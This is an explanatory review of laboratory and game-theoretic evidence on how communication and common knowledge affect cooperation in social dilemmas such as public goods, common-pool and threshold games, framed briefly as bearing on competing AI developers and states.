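# Communication and shared knowledge in social dilemmas: the laboratory evidence and its bearing on AI developers and states

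## Social dilemmas and how they are studied in the laboratory

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave this early formal definition in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Most of his examples are ordinary. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, the city wanted residents to cycle or walk. Each resident did better by driving, since one more car hardly changed the air and a cyclist breathed everyone else's exhaust anyway, but when everyone drove, they were all worse off than if everyone had cycled.

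The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the states that compete over them, may be in a similar position: each may gain by pressing ahead, while all might be safer if all held back. Many of the people involved already agree that there is a danger, and they can talk to each other. Whether parties in that position cooperate is partly an empirical question, and for about fifty years economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied a small version of it in groups of people playing for money. In *Public Goods*, Ledyard (1993) surveyed the work up to then and listed the findings that researchers generally accepted, though he advised some scepticism about all of them. According to these findings, players begin by contributing about half of what would be best for the group, contribute less as the game goes on, and contribute more if they can talk face to face.

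Dawes had already hypothesized that people cooperate only if they understand the dilemma they are in and have some reason to believe that the others will not defect. Talking could give them both, and knowing about the others, including what the others know, could give them that reason.

### From two players to a common fund

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, investigators separate two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Laboratory versions use money instead of sentences. For example, two players might each earn 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while if only one defects, she earns 5 dollars and the other earns nothing. A player's best reply is the choice that earns her the most, given what the others do. Here defecting is the best reply whether the other player cooperates (5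 dollars against 3) or defects (1 against 0), which makes it a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. If both players defect, neither can gain by changing only her own choice, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. Yet each player would earn more if both cooperated.

The linear public goods game extends this to a group and lets people choose how much to cooperate. Each player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The return per token, which economists call the marginal per capita return (MPCR), is the amount a contributor gets back from each token she puts in. The game is a dilemma when this return is below 1, so that she loses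 money by contributing, but the return times the number of players is above 1, so that her contribution makes the group richer.

A much-used version comes from the Zurich economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four players received 20 tokens each in every round, with a return of 0.4 per token. A player's earnings for the round were

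20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added up).

A player who gives one token loses that token and gets 0.4 back, so she is 0.6 down. Each of the other three gains 0.4, so the group as a whole is 0.6 up. If players either keep everything or give everything, one player's earnings look like this:

| How many of the other three give all 20 | Earnings if you keep 20 | Earnings if you give 20 |
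| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 8 |
| One | 28 | 16 |
| Two | 36 | 24 |
| Three | 44 | 32 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping than by giving. Each player earns 20 if all four keep and 32 if all four give. A lone free-rider, someone who benefits from the others' contributions while contributing little or nothing, earns 44 and leaves the three givers with 24 each.

Efficiency is the group's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. Four full contributors earn 128 tokens together, which is 100 per cent. One free-rider reduces the total to 116, or 91 per cent. If nobody contributes, the group still has its original 80 tokens, so its efficiency is 62.5 per cent even though no one has cooperated. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales the measure so that universal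 free-riding counts as 0 and full contribution as 1. On this scale, a group with one free-rider scores 0.75.

Contributions and efficiency can also move in opposite directions. Alsobay and colleagues let players in some groups pay to fine each other. In the first wave of their experiments, fines raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered rescaled efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 because both the person imposing a fine and the person fined lost money. The drop in efficiency was smaller in a second wave. A measure reported to have "raised cooperation" may therefore have led people to contribute more but earn less.

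### Games in which the best reply depends on the others

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of giving to a fund. The usual example is Garrett Hardin's common pasture, where each herdsman adds animals until the grass fails. In Dawes's numerical version, ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each. If a herdsman with one bull adds a second, the weight of every bull falls to 900 pounds. His two bulls together weigh 1,800 pounds, a gain of 800 pounds for him, but the total weight on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

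Ledyard describes a laboratory version that James Walker, Roy Gardner and Elinor Ostrom published in 1990. A token kept out of the common pool earns a safe 5 points. A token invested in the pool earns 23 points, less a quarter of a point for every token anyone invests there. A group of eight players does best by investing 36 tokens in total, or 4.5 each. But if seven of them invest 4.5, the eighth earns most by investing about 20. The only outcome in which no player could earn more by changing their own investment is 8 tokens each, or 64 in total. The group's earnings above the safe return are then about two-fifths of what they would be at 36 tokens.

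This game does not strictly meet Dawes's definition, because no single choice is best whatever the others do. A player who expects the others to put in more than 72 tokens should put in none. Van Lange et al. (2013) point out that researchers have defined social dilemmas in different ways, and the looser definition, in which people are tempted to overuse a resource but gain together from restraint, covers the pasture too.

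The gap between individual and common interest is narrower still in a coordination game, where each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, and the only obstacle is that each may not trust the other to join in.

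A threshold game combines a coordination problem with an incentive to free-ride. The group must reach a set total to obtain a benefit or avoid a loss. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the fund pays every player 16 tokens if they contribute at least 40 in total and nothing if they fall short, with no refunds. If each gives 10, each ends up with 26. A player who gives 9 instead brings the total to 39 and finishes with 11, so giving 10 is a best reply to three others who give 10. If nobody gives, no player can reach 40 alone, so keeping everything is also a best reply. The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one. A player can still gain by free-riding if the other three contribute 40 without her, since she then keeps her tokens and earns 36. Collective-risk games have the same structure, with a shared loss in place of the bonus. In these games, according to the Open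 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a risk hits all members equally if the group misses its target.

It matters a good deal which of these games a real situation resembles, because a promise from the others to contribute may give a purely self-interested player a reason to contribute in the threshold game but not in the linear public goods game.

### What counts as talk

Most experiments on communication allow only cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing, bind no one and do not change the payoffs. One kind is a pledge, in which a player states how much they intend to contribute. If all four players in the example pledge 20 tokens, the table of earnings does not change, and a player who breaks the pledge while the others keep it still earns 44. On the standard assumption that players care only about their own money, game theorists predict no contributions in that game, with or without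 talk.

Fines, unlike talk, change how much a player earns by free-riding. In some rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players could assign points to one another, at a rising cost to the player who assigned them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. An experiment that combines talk with fines or a binding contract therefore does not show the effect of talk alone.

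### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

If an experimenter gives each of four players a sealed note saying that the threshold is 40 tokens, and each player reads it, the threshold is shared knowledge. All four know it, but they may not know that the others do. Anna cannot tell whether Ben's note had the same number on it, or anything at all. If the experimenter instead reads the note aloud to all four in one room, the threshold becomes common knowledge. Anna knows it, knows that Ben knows it, knows that Ben knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

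According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. People don't work through an endless chain of beliefs. Deutchman treats common knowledge as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that stands in for the chain.

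The difference between the sealed notes and the announcement is easiest to see in the threshold game. Anna is willing to give 10 tokens if she expects the others to do the same. If Ben has not heard about the threshold, he has no particular reason to give 10, and her contribution is wasted. Even if she is certain that he has heard, he may hold back because he doubts that she has. In a single round of the linear game, what the others know or believe should not matter to a player who wants only money, because keeping the tokens always pays best. It can still matter to a player who would like to contribute but does not want to be the only one.

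### Inside a typical session

Fehr and Gächter's procedure is typical. They brought 24 people at a time into a computer laboratory and never told them who else was in their group. Participants earned 5 Swiss rappen per token, paid in cash. They were not allowed to talk, and anyone who did would be excluded from the experiment and receive no payment. The instructions used neutral words, calling the common fund a "project" and fines "points".

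At that exchange rate the sums were small. If all four players gave everything, each earned 1.60 francs for the round, while a player who gave nothing when the other three gave everything would have earned 2.20. Paying real money lets the experimenter control what players earn, but not what they want. Dawes observed that few people would choose 500 dollars for themselves and nothing for a friend over 498 dollars each. Some players may therefore feel no dilemma even when the payoff table describes one.

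Experimenters also choose whether to keep the same people together from round to round. Fehr and Gächter kept groups fixed for ten rounds in some sessions, the "Partner" condition, and in others had the computer reshuffle all 24 people after every round, the "Stranger" condition. In the reshuffled sessions, the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was under one in a thousand, so a player had almost nothing to gain from impressing her current group. In the rounds without fines, players learned only their group's total after each round, so they could not tell which of the others had held back. The design is now routine enough to be used in teaching. In CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, students play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of four with 20 tokens each.

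Small changes to such a procedure can affect the results. Ledyard argued that public goods experiments are more sensitive than market experiments, because one person's mistake barely disturbs a market but affects everyone in a public goods game. He counted twelve choices behind even a very simple design, among them the number of players, whether they may discuss the game and whether they see each other. For each, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions, but for most he could also find studies with no effect or the opposite one. Alsobay and colleagues varied fourteen features at once across 360 combinations, with 7,100 participants recruited online. They found that whether players could use a chat window was the best single predictor of whether fines helped or hurt a group's earnings.

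Neither list includes what players know about the payoffs. Ledyard counts the structure of information, and how far it is common knowledge, as part of any experimental environment, but it is not among his twelve choices. Alsobay and colleagues varied whether players knew the number of rounds and whether they saw each other's earnings, but players always knew the payoff rules. Experimenters usually want the payoffs to be common knowledge, because the textbook prediction assumes it, so they commonly read the instructions aloud to the whole room. Fehr and Gächter gave each participant a written sheet with the formula for everyone's income, followed by control questions, and they state that the payoffs were common knowledge. The questions tested each participant's own arithmetic but could not show whether a participant believed that the other three had also understood the game.

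Some laboratory work suggests that this last step can fail. In *Economics in the Laboratory*, Smith (1994) concluded from laboratory experiments that common information is not enough to produce common knowledge or common expectations. *To See Is To Believe* (Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, 2012) studied experimental asset markets, where traders often push prices far from what an asset is worth. It proposed that training reduces this mispricing partly because traders who know that the others have been trained are less uncertain about how those others will behave.

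Most experiments on social dilemmas build in common knowledge of the payoffs and do not test it. When talk raises contributions in such an experiment, the participants have just had the payoffs explained to them by someone with no stake in the game. The standard design does not test how much talk would achieve among parties who disagree about the payoffs, or who doubt that their rivals see the same danger.

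## What game theory predicts about talk and shared knowledge

The baseline for judging what talk adds in an experiment is how players would behave if they cared only about money, understood the payoffs, and all knew this about each other. In a single round of the four-player game described earlier, such players keep everything, because keeping earns each of them 12 tokens more than giving, whatever the others do. Promises may change what a player expects of the others, but they do not change that difference. Every player can work this out, so nobody has a reason to believe a promise.

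Talk can still be useful among selfish people. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement about what the speaker will do. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by doing what she said. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests, because she gains nothing by sending her friend to the wrong place. A promise to cooperate in a one-round dilemma fails both, because the speaker does best by defecting even if the other player believes her, and she wants him to believe her whether or not the promise is true.

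### A known last round

Suppose the four players play ten rounds and talk before each one. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so selfish players keep everything, whatever happened earlier. In round nine they all foresee this. Giving in round nine cannot bring about cooperation in round ten, so they keep everything then too. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies to a thousand rounds as well as to ten. A player's warning that she will stop giving if anyone else holds back has no effect, because the others expect her to give nothing anyway.

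A mediator would not help either. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, notes that players defect in every round in every correlated equilibrium of the finitely repeated game. In a correlated equilibrium, players may act on outside signals, such as private advice from a mediator, and none of them gains by ignoring the advice.

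But the argument depends heavily on what players know about each other. Neyman showed that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. In his model, the players always know the number to within one round and nearly always know it exactly. They may also know that the others know it, and so on through many levels, but cooperation can still be an equilibrium if this chain of knowledge stops at some level.

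In experiments, contributions begin far above zero and fall towards it only in later rounds, so at least one of the benchmark's assumptions must be wrong for many players.

### No known last round

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the game continues. The four players agree that each will give 20 tokens for as long as everyone does, and that if anyone ever gives less, all of them will keep everything from then on. A player who sticks to this can expect

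32 + 32δ + 32δ² + … = 32 / (1 − δ).

A player who keeps her tokens now earns 44 once and 20 in every later round:

44 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ).

The first sum is at least as large as the second if

δ ≥ (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5.

She gains 12 tokens today and loses 12 in each later round, so the threat deters her if she expects at least one more round on average. The threat is also credible, because keeping everything is her best reply once the others keep everything.

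The condition changes with the details of the game. If the others need two rounds to notice that someone has stopped giving, the free-rider earns 44 for two rounds, and δ must be at least about 0.71. If the group grows to eight and the experimenter still multiplies the fund by 1.6, the return per token falls to 0.2, a lone free-rider earns 48, and δ must be at least 0.57. If the group grows to eight and the return stays at 0.4, each player loses much more when cooperation ends, so δ only has to be at least 0.21.

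Even when δ is high enough, the four players may not cooperate, because keeping everything in every round is still an equilibrium. Suppose a player thinks that the other three will either all follow the agreement or all ignore it. If she contributes in the first round and they ignore it, she loses 12 tokens. At δ = 0.5, she should follow the agreement only if she is certain that they will. At 0.6 she needs to think there is at least a two-thirds chance that they will, at 0.75 a one-third chance, and at 0.9 a one-in-nine chance.

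Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, varied it by having people play in groups of two to nine while holding constant the minimum δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, and they attribute the decline to the greater risk of relying on more people. Talk could help even selfish players cooperate by raising their confidence that the others will follow the agreement.

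### Doubt about the other player

Players can also cooperate when they know which round is last, if one of them is slightly unsure what kind of player she faces. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analysed a case in which one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

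Suppose Anna and Ben play the dollar version described earlier, with 3 dollars each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and nothing for the other if only one defects. Anna is selfish, but Ben thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she plays tit-for-tat. If she defects after he has cooperated, both know that she is selfish, backward induction applies, and they earn 1 dollar a round until the end. If she goes on cooperating, Ben learns nothing and has good reason to cooperate too, since he earns 3 dollars in every remaining round if she does play tit-for-tat and loses little if she doesn't. With many rounds left, Anna does better by acting like a tit-for-tat player. Near the end, her reputation is worth less than the gain from defecting.

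Kreps and colleagues derived a limit on how long defection at the end of the game can last. With these payoffs and a probability q of tit-for-tat, Anna is certain to copy the tit-for-tat player while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, which is 62 rounds when q is one in ten. In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, neither player defects until 63 or fewer rounds remain. The limit is the same whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. They point out that it is loose, so cooperation may last longer.

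Cooperation can continue even if Ben finds out that Anna is selfish, as long as she is not sure that he has. She continues to act like a tit-for-tat player, and he acts as if he were fooled, because he benefits too. The same happens if she knows that he has found out but he is not sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation until near the end remains rational so long as it is not common knowledge that Anna is not a tit-for-tat player. Telling them both together that she is selfish would make this common knowledge and end their cooperation, even if neither learned anything new about her.

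The result is weaker if Ben suspects something less specific than tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues also let each player suspect that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. They found one equilibrium in which the players cooperate until the last few rounds, but also others in which they don't, so the players must expect cooperation for it to happen. Each player must also have this doubt about the other. If everyone knows that one of the two is an ordinary selfish player, both defect throughout.

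Common knowledge does less damage to cooperation when some players really are reciprocators. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, assumed that everyone knows how many players in a public goods game are selfish and how many return what others give. Selfish players then contribute early on, because this draws later contributions from the reciprocators, and contribute less as fewer rounds remain. The result requires reciprocators to reward, at least to some degree, contributions they know to be self-interested. Ambrus and Pathak acknowledge that their assumptions about reciprocity are strong.

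Not knowing their place in the order of moves can also help people cooperate in a game they play only once. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) models selfish players who decide one after another whether to contribute, after seeing what some of their predecessors did. Full contribution can be an equilibrium because each player may contribute in the hope that someone behind her will see it and follow, whereas a player who knew she was last would keep her money.

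### When breaking a promise has a cost

Many people also care about something other than their own money. Chakraborty (2023) estimated from an experiment on repeated cooperation that 40 to 49 per cent of subjects were selfish, 36 to 45 per cent wanted the highest joint earnings, and 6 to 20 per cent were altruistic.

Suppose a player has promised to give 20 tokens. If the others kept their promises, letting them down would feel as bad to her as losing 15 tokens, but if they broke theirs, she would not mind breaking hers.

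| What the other three do | You give 20 | You promise 20 and keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All give 20 | 32 | 44 − 15 = 29 |
| All keep 20 | 8 | 20 |

Her best reply is now to give if the others give and to keep if they keep. If all four feel this way, the dilemma becomes a coordination game. For this to happen, the bad feeling must outweigh 12 tokens, which were worth only 0.60 francs in Fehr and Gächter's sessions. If breaking her word bothered her just as much when the others broke theirs, giving would be her best reply whether they gave or kept, and she would face no dilemma.

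Farrell and Rabin read the experimental evidence in a similar way. They wrote that the prisoner's dilemma, when people play it for moderate stakes, is really a coordination game, because people want to cooperate if the other player does. If so, talk need not create any obligation. Players who were already willing to cooperate may learn from it that the others are willing too.

Even in a coordination game, players may have good reason to distrust what they hear. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), and Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Whatever a hunter plans to do, she wants her partner to hunt the stag, since that raises her own payoff from 0 to 9 if she hunts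 the stag and from 7 to 8 if she hunts rabbits. She would say "let's hunt the stag" in either case, so the message doesn't reveal her plan. It is self-committing, because she would want to follow through if her partner believed her, but not self-signalling, because she would want to be believed even if she planned to hunt rabbits.

The same problem arises when one firm proposes to another that both cut output to raise prices, because a firm that means to cheat would also like its rival to cut. Farrell and Rabin took the objection seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on hunting the stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection in two-player coordination games. Talk moved players towards the better equilibrium, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile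 when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as Aumann had argued.

In the four-player example, a bad feeling that costs a promise-breaker 15 tokens is not enough to meet Aumann's objection. A player who plans to break her promise still prefers the others to give, because she ends up with 29 tokens instead of 20. She would rather they kept their tokens only if the bad feeling cost her more than 24, and only then is her promise self-signalling. The others cannot see how bad she would feel, so they have to guess.

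Players have less reason to lie in a threshold game. In the earlier version, four players with 20 tokens each receive a bonus of 16 if together they give 40. A player who promises 10 and gives nothing ends up with 20 whether or not the others believed her, because the group falls short without her share. She gains by lying only if the others would make up the difference. Players may still disagree about how to divide the contributions. Contributions of 13, 13, 13 and 1 also reach the threshold, and no player can then do better by changing only her own contribution, so each has a reason to argue for a split in which she gives less. Farrell and Rabin warn that players can lose much of the gain from coordinating in such disputes.

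### Talk in evolving populations

In evolutionary models, simulated players follow fixed strategies instead of reasoning about what to do, and higher-earning strategies spread because other players copy them. Cheap talk appears to have no effect here either, because it does not change the payoffs.

*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) models a game in which each player first signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent, then chooses whether to give up some earnings to help the other player. Some players signal and always cooperate, and some stay silent and always defect. Conditional cooperators signal and then help only those who also signalled, while liars signal and always defect. The last two strategies earn slightly less, to account for the effort of thinking. When anyone could meet anyone, defectors took over unless earnings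 had very little influence on whom players copied. On a grid where each player dealt only with four neighbours, some cooperation survived. Conditional cooperators displaced silent defectors, and were then displaced by unconditional cooperators, who avoided the cost of thinking. Defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators, and the cycle began again.

These four strategies are half of those the game allows. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) simulated all eight in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. Talk still failed when anyone could meet anyone. On the grid, high cooperation survived in harsher dilemmas, where the cost of cooperating was up to about 0.3 times the net gain from mutual cooperation, compared with about 0.15 with four strategies. One added strategy was important to this result. Its followers never signal, defect against anyone who does,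 and cooperate with anyone who doesn't. Liars, who had dominated some versions of the four-strategy model, were fragile in the full one, though they still sharply reduced cooperation in harsher dilemmas with moderate thinking costs.

The results changed a lot when the modellers added strategies, which is a reason for caution. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar weakness in Robert Axelrod's simulations, where cooperation did well partly because Axelrod had restricted the strategies. When Nachbar removed that advantage, cooperation eventually died out, though it could flourish for long periods first. The newer models also assume that nobody mishears a signal and that players do not remember earlier rounds. In both, talk still needed some structure that let cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

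### What the experiments can test

The accounts disagree about where talk should raise contributions in the four-player game.

| What the players are like | One round | Ten rounds, last one known | Always a better than even chance of another round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, and all know it | No effect | No effect | Can help them settle on cooperating |
| Selfish, but others think they may be reciprocators | No effect | Can help early on, but not in the last round | Can help them settle on cooperating |
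| Unwilling to break a promise for 12 tokens | Raises contributions | Raises contributions, even in the last round | Raises contributions |

A single anonymous round is therefore the clearest test, because reputation and the threat of later punishment cannot explain a rise in contributions after talk. If contributions do rise, either the players care about more than money or they have misunderstood the game. If talk works because people dislike breaking promises, its effect should shrink as the gain from breaking one grows, unless the discomfort also grows with the sum at stake.

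The theory also predicts that more knowledge can help or hurt, depending on its content. Announcing the threshold to everyone at once should help a group reach it. Announcing before a ten-round game that every player is selfish should make contributions collapse sooner, while announcing that some players are reciprocators could keep contributions going.

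## Experiments with and without talk, singly and pooled

A single round with private choices is the clearest test of the effect of talk, and Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee ran one in 1977. According to Dawes's review, people played for real money in groups of eight, and the experimenters varied what the groups did in the roughly ten minutes before choosing.

Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski (1976) used the same game in *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma* and reported its payoffs. Cooperators received $2.50 and defectors received $12. Each defection also cost every member of the group $1.50, including the defector, but nobody's payoff could fall below zero.

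| How many of the other seven defect | Earnings if you cooperate | Earnings if you defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.50 | 10.50 |
| One | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Two | 0 | 7.50 |
| Three | 0 | 6.00 |
| Seven | 0 | 0 |

If two or more players defect, the cooperators get nothing. A player who expects the others to cooperate gives up 8 dollars by cooperating too, compared with 0.60 francs in Fehr and Gächter's sessions.

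| What the group did before choosing | Share who cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| Did not talk | 30 per cent |
| Estimated how many people in Eugene, Oregon, had various incomes | 32 per cent |
| Discussed the game, without asking anyone for a commitment | 72 per cent |
| Discussed the game, then each player announced a choice to the group | 71 per cent |

The groups that estimated incomes got to know each other a little and talked for about as long as the groups that discussed the game, but cooperated no more than the silent groups did. The gain of about 40 points therefore came from talking about the dilemma itself. Selfish players who understood the payoffs would have defected in all four conditions.

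The announcements added nothing. Every player promised to cooperate, which Dawes calls the only reasonable thing to say whatever one intends, and 29 per cent of them then defected. Since everyone made the same promise, it didn't help players tell who would keep it, and they were very poor at predicting which of the others would cooperate. Dawes cautions that the experimenters had demanded these promises. Promises that arise during discussion may be worth more.

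The game had only one round, so a player had no reputation to protect within it, but she may have worried about what would happen afterwards. Choices were private, though each player could work out from her own payoff how many of the others had defected. Players told each other that if you defected you were "going to have to live with it the rest of your life", and some asked to leave by the back door. In a pretest with public choices, the three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators were presumably long gone. The experimenters became unwilling to run the game with groups who already knew each other, because it might damage their friendships. Talk between people in the same room is therefore not quite the "cheap talk" of the theory, in which messages do not themselves affect payoffs.

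The sociologist Phillip Bonacich heard similar things on tapes of his five-person games from the 1970s, where players joked about pushing a defector down the stairs or denouncing him in the student newspaper. In his two experiments, 93 and 94 per cent of choices were cooperative. But he let every group talk, so we can't tell from his results how many players would have cooperated without talking.

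Most of the other early comparisons that Dawes reviews also favour talk, though some are weak. In a 1962 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, the talk was unplanned and happened during a break. The game Bixenstine and colleagues used in 1966 was not strictly a dilemma, because defecting was not always the better choice. Caldwell (1976) asked players to act as if each point were worth a dollar. Talk alone raised cooperation in his game, but not by enough to rule out chance, and he suspected that people playing for real money would have been less inclined to treat it as a contest. Cooperation rose clearly only when players could both talk and punish defectors.

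An ethical appeal may also raise cooperation among people who do not talk to each other. Dawes and colleagues recruited 143 people through newspaper advertisements and put them in twenty silent groups. The experimenter read half of the groups a long statement about the ethics of the choice, with whaling as its main example. In these groups 63 per cent cooperated, compared with 24 per cent in the others. A similar statement raised cooperation from 54 to 68 per cent among students in Santa Barbara. The 63 per cent was somewhat below the rate in groups that could talk, but the researchers did not test the difference because the two situations differed so much.

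### Talk in repeated games

Agreements have to last longer when people play the same game repeatedly. In *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, Isaac and Walker (1988) switched talk on or off partway through a repeated public goods game. Without talk, contributions in this kind of game approached zero over the rounds. Talk significantly improved the groups' results.

Switching talk on or off partway through lets the experimenter compare a group with itself, keeping the same people and payoffs. If silent rounds come first and contributions rise once talk begins, the usual decline over time can't explain the rise. If talk comes first and contributions later fall, the result is harder to interpret. The fall may be due to the silence or to the usual decline, and people who have talked also remember what they agreed. Isaac and Walker looked separately at groups that had talked earlier but no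 longer could, and checked their results in more complicated versions of the game.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups draw on a common pool like the one described earlier, in which eight players do best by investing 36 tokens in total. Some groups could talk once and others repeatedly. A third set could not talk but could repeatedly punish one another, and a fourth talked once and could then punish. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's argument that promises are only words unless someone has the power to enforce them.

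Comparing one conversation with several shows whether groups need to renew an agreement, or respond to people who break it, to keep it going. Comparing punishment alone with punishment after a conversation shows whether players need to agree on what deserves punishment. Such agreement matters more in a common-pool game, where somebody has to work out the best total and the group has to divide it, than in the linear public goods game, where everyone can see that giving everything is best for the group. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that people can govern themselves without an outside enforcer.

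How much talk helps may depend on how much each player can take. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, 2014) describes two common-pool games, one giving each player 10 units of effort to spend and the other 25. Without talk, play in both games drifted towards the selfish equilibrium. When players could talk before every round, groups with 10 units each quickly reached nearly 100 per cent of the best possible net return from the pool, while groups with 25 units each improved only to about 60 per cent.

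The payoffs that Ledyard reports from the earlier experiment by Walker, Gardner and Ostrom suggest a reason. Suppose eight players agree to invest 4.5 tokens each, and one breaks the agreement. She does best by investing all her tokens if she has 10, and about 20 if she has 25. The table shows how many points players earn beyond the safe return.

| | Everyone keeps the agreement | One player breaks it, with 10 tokens | One player breaks it, with 25 tokens |
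| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The player who breaks it | 40.5 | 76 | 102.5 |
| Each of the other seven | 40.5 | 34 | 23 |
| The group | 324 | 316 | 264 |

When each player has 10 tokens, a broken promise reduces the group's earnings by about 2 per cent, and the other players may hardly notice. When each has 25, it reduces them by 19 per cent, and each of the others loses more than two-fifths of her earnings. If three of the eight players invest 20 tokens each, everyone who invests in the pool earns less than she would have by staying out. The temptation to defect is larger with 25 tokens, and fewer defectors are enough to make the agreement worthless.

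### What an average effect of 1.01 means

Each of these experiments used one game, one kind of participant and one way of talking. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of effects from separate studies. Across 45 effects, talk increased cooperation by an average of d = 1.01, which is large by the standards of psychology.

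The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. If people in silent groups give 8 tokens out of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a d of 1.01 means that people who can talk give about 14. If contributions follow a bell curve, the average person in a talking group gives more than about 84 per cent of people in silent groups do.

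Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine studies that measured cooperation in dollars, tokens or yes-or-no choices. A common conversion for yes-or-no choices turns the 1977 result of Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 72 per cent cooperation against 31, into a d of about 0.96, which is fairly typical for this literature.

But d also depends on whether the researcher measures variation among individuals or among groups. The whaling statement in Eugene shows this, although it did not involve talk between players. The same conversion gives a d of about 0.9 if one compares individuals. Dawes and colleagues compared the averages of ten groups with those of ten others, and their test result corresponds to a d of about 2.2. The statement changed behaviour by the same amount in both calculations, but group averages vary less than individuals do. Two experiments in which talk raises contributions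 equally can therefore have quite different values of d.

Balliet also found that talk had a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones. This fits Martínez-Martínez and Normann's point about the risk of relying on more people, since reassurance may then matter more. In repeated games, whether people talked before or during the game made no statistically detectable difference. This is limited evidence that timing doesn't matter, because most of the 45 experiments were not designed to compare the timing of talk, and an average over different games could easily hide a difference that matters when a group can lose a lot from one defector.

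The effect was also larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who exchanged written messages cooperated more than about 68 per cent of people in silent groups, compared with 89 per cent for face-to-face talk. If every experiment belonged to one of these two kinds, face-to-face experiments would account for roughly three-quarters of the weight in the overall average of 1.01. That average is therefore a poor starting point for estimating what messages between distant parties can achieve. Writing itself may not be the weakness, however, since *Communication and punishment in voluntary contribution experiments* (2006) reports that an anonymous chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person.

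### Comparing thousands of cooperation rates

Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, used a much larger set of experiments. They collected 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and linear public goods games between adult strangers, and estimated how the rate varied with features of the game. This method can include experiments with no silent comparison group, such as those in which every group could talk.

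Their estimates are in log odds. In an analysis that controlled for the type of study and the participants, the estimated effect of talk was 0.528, which would raise a cooperation rate of 50 per cent to about 63. It would raise the 31 per cent in the silent groups of 1977 to about 43, well below the 72 per cent who cooperated after talking about the game. The larger estimate of 0.866 in their full model would raise it to about 52. The 1977 experiment may therefore lead people to expect too much from talk.

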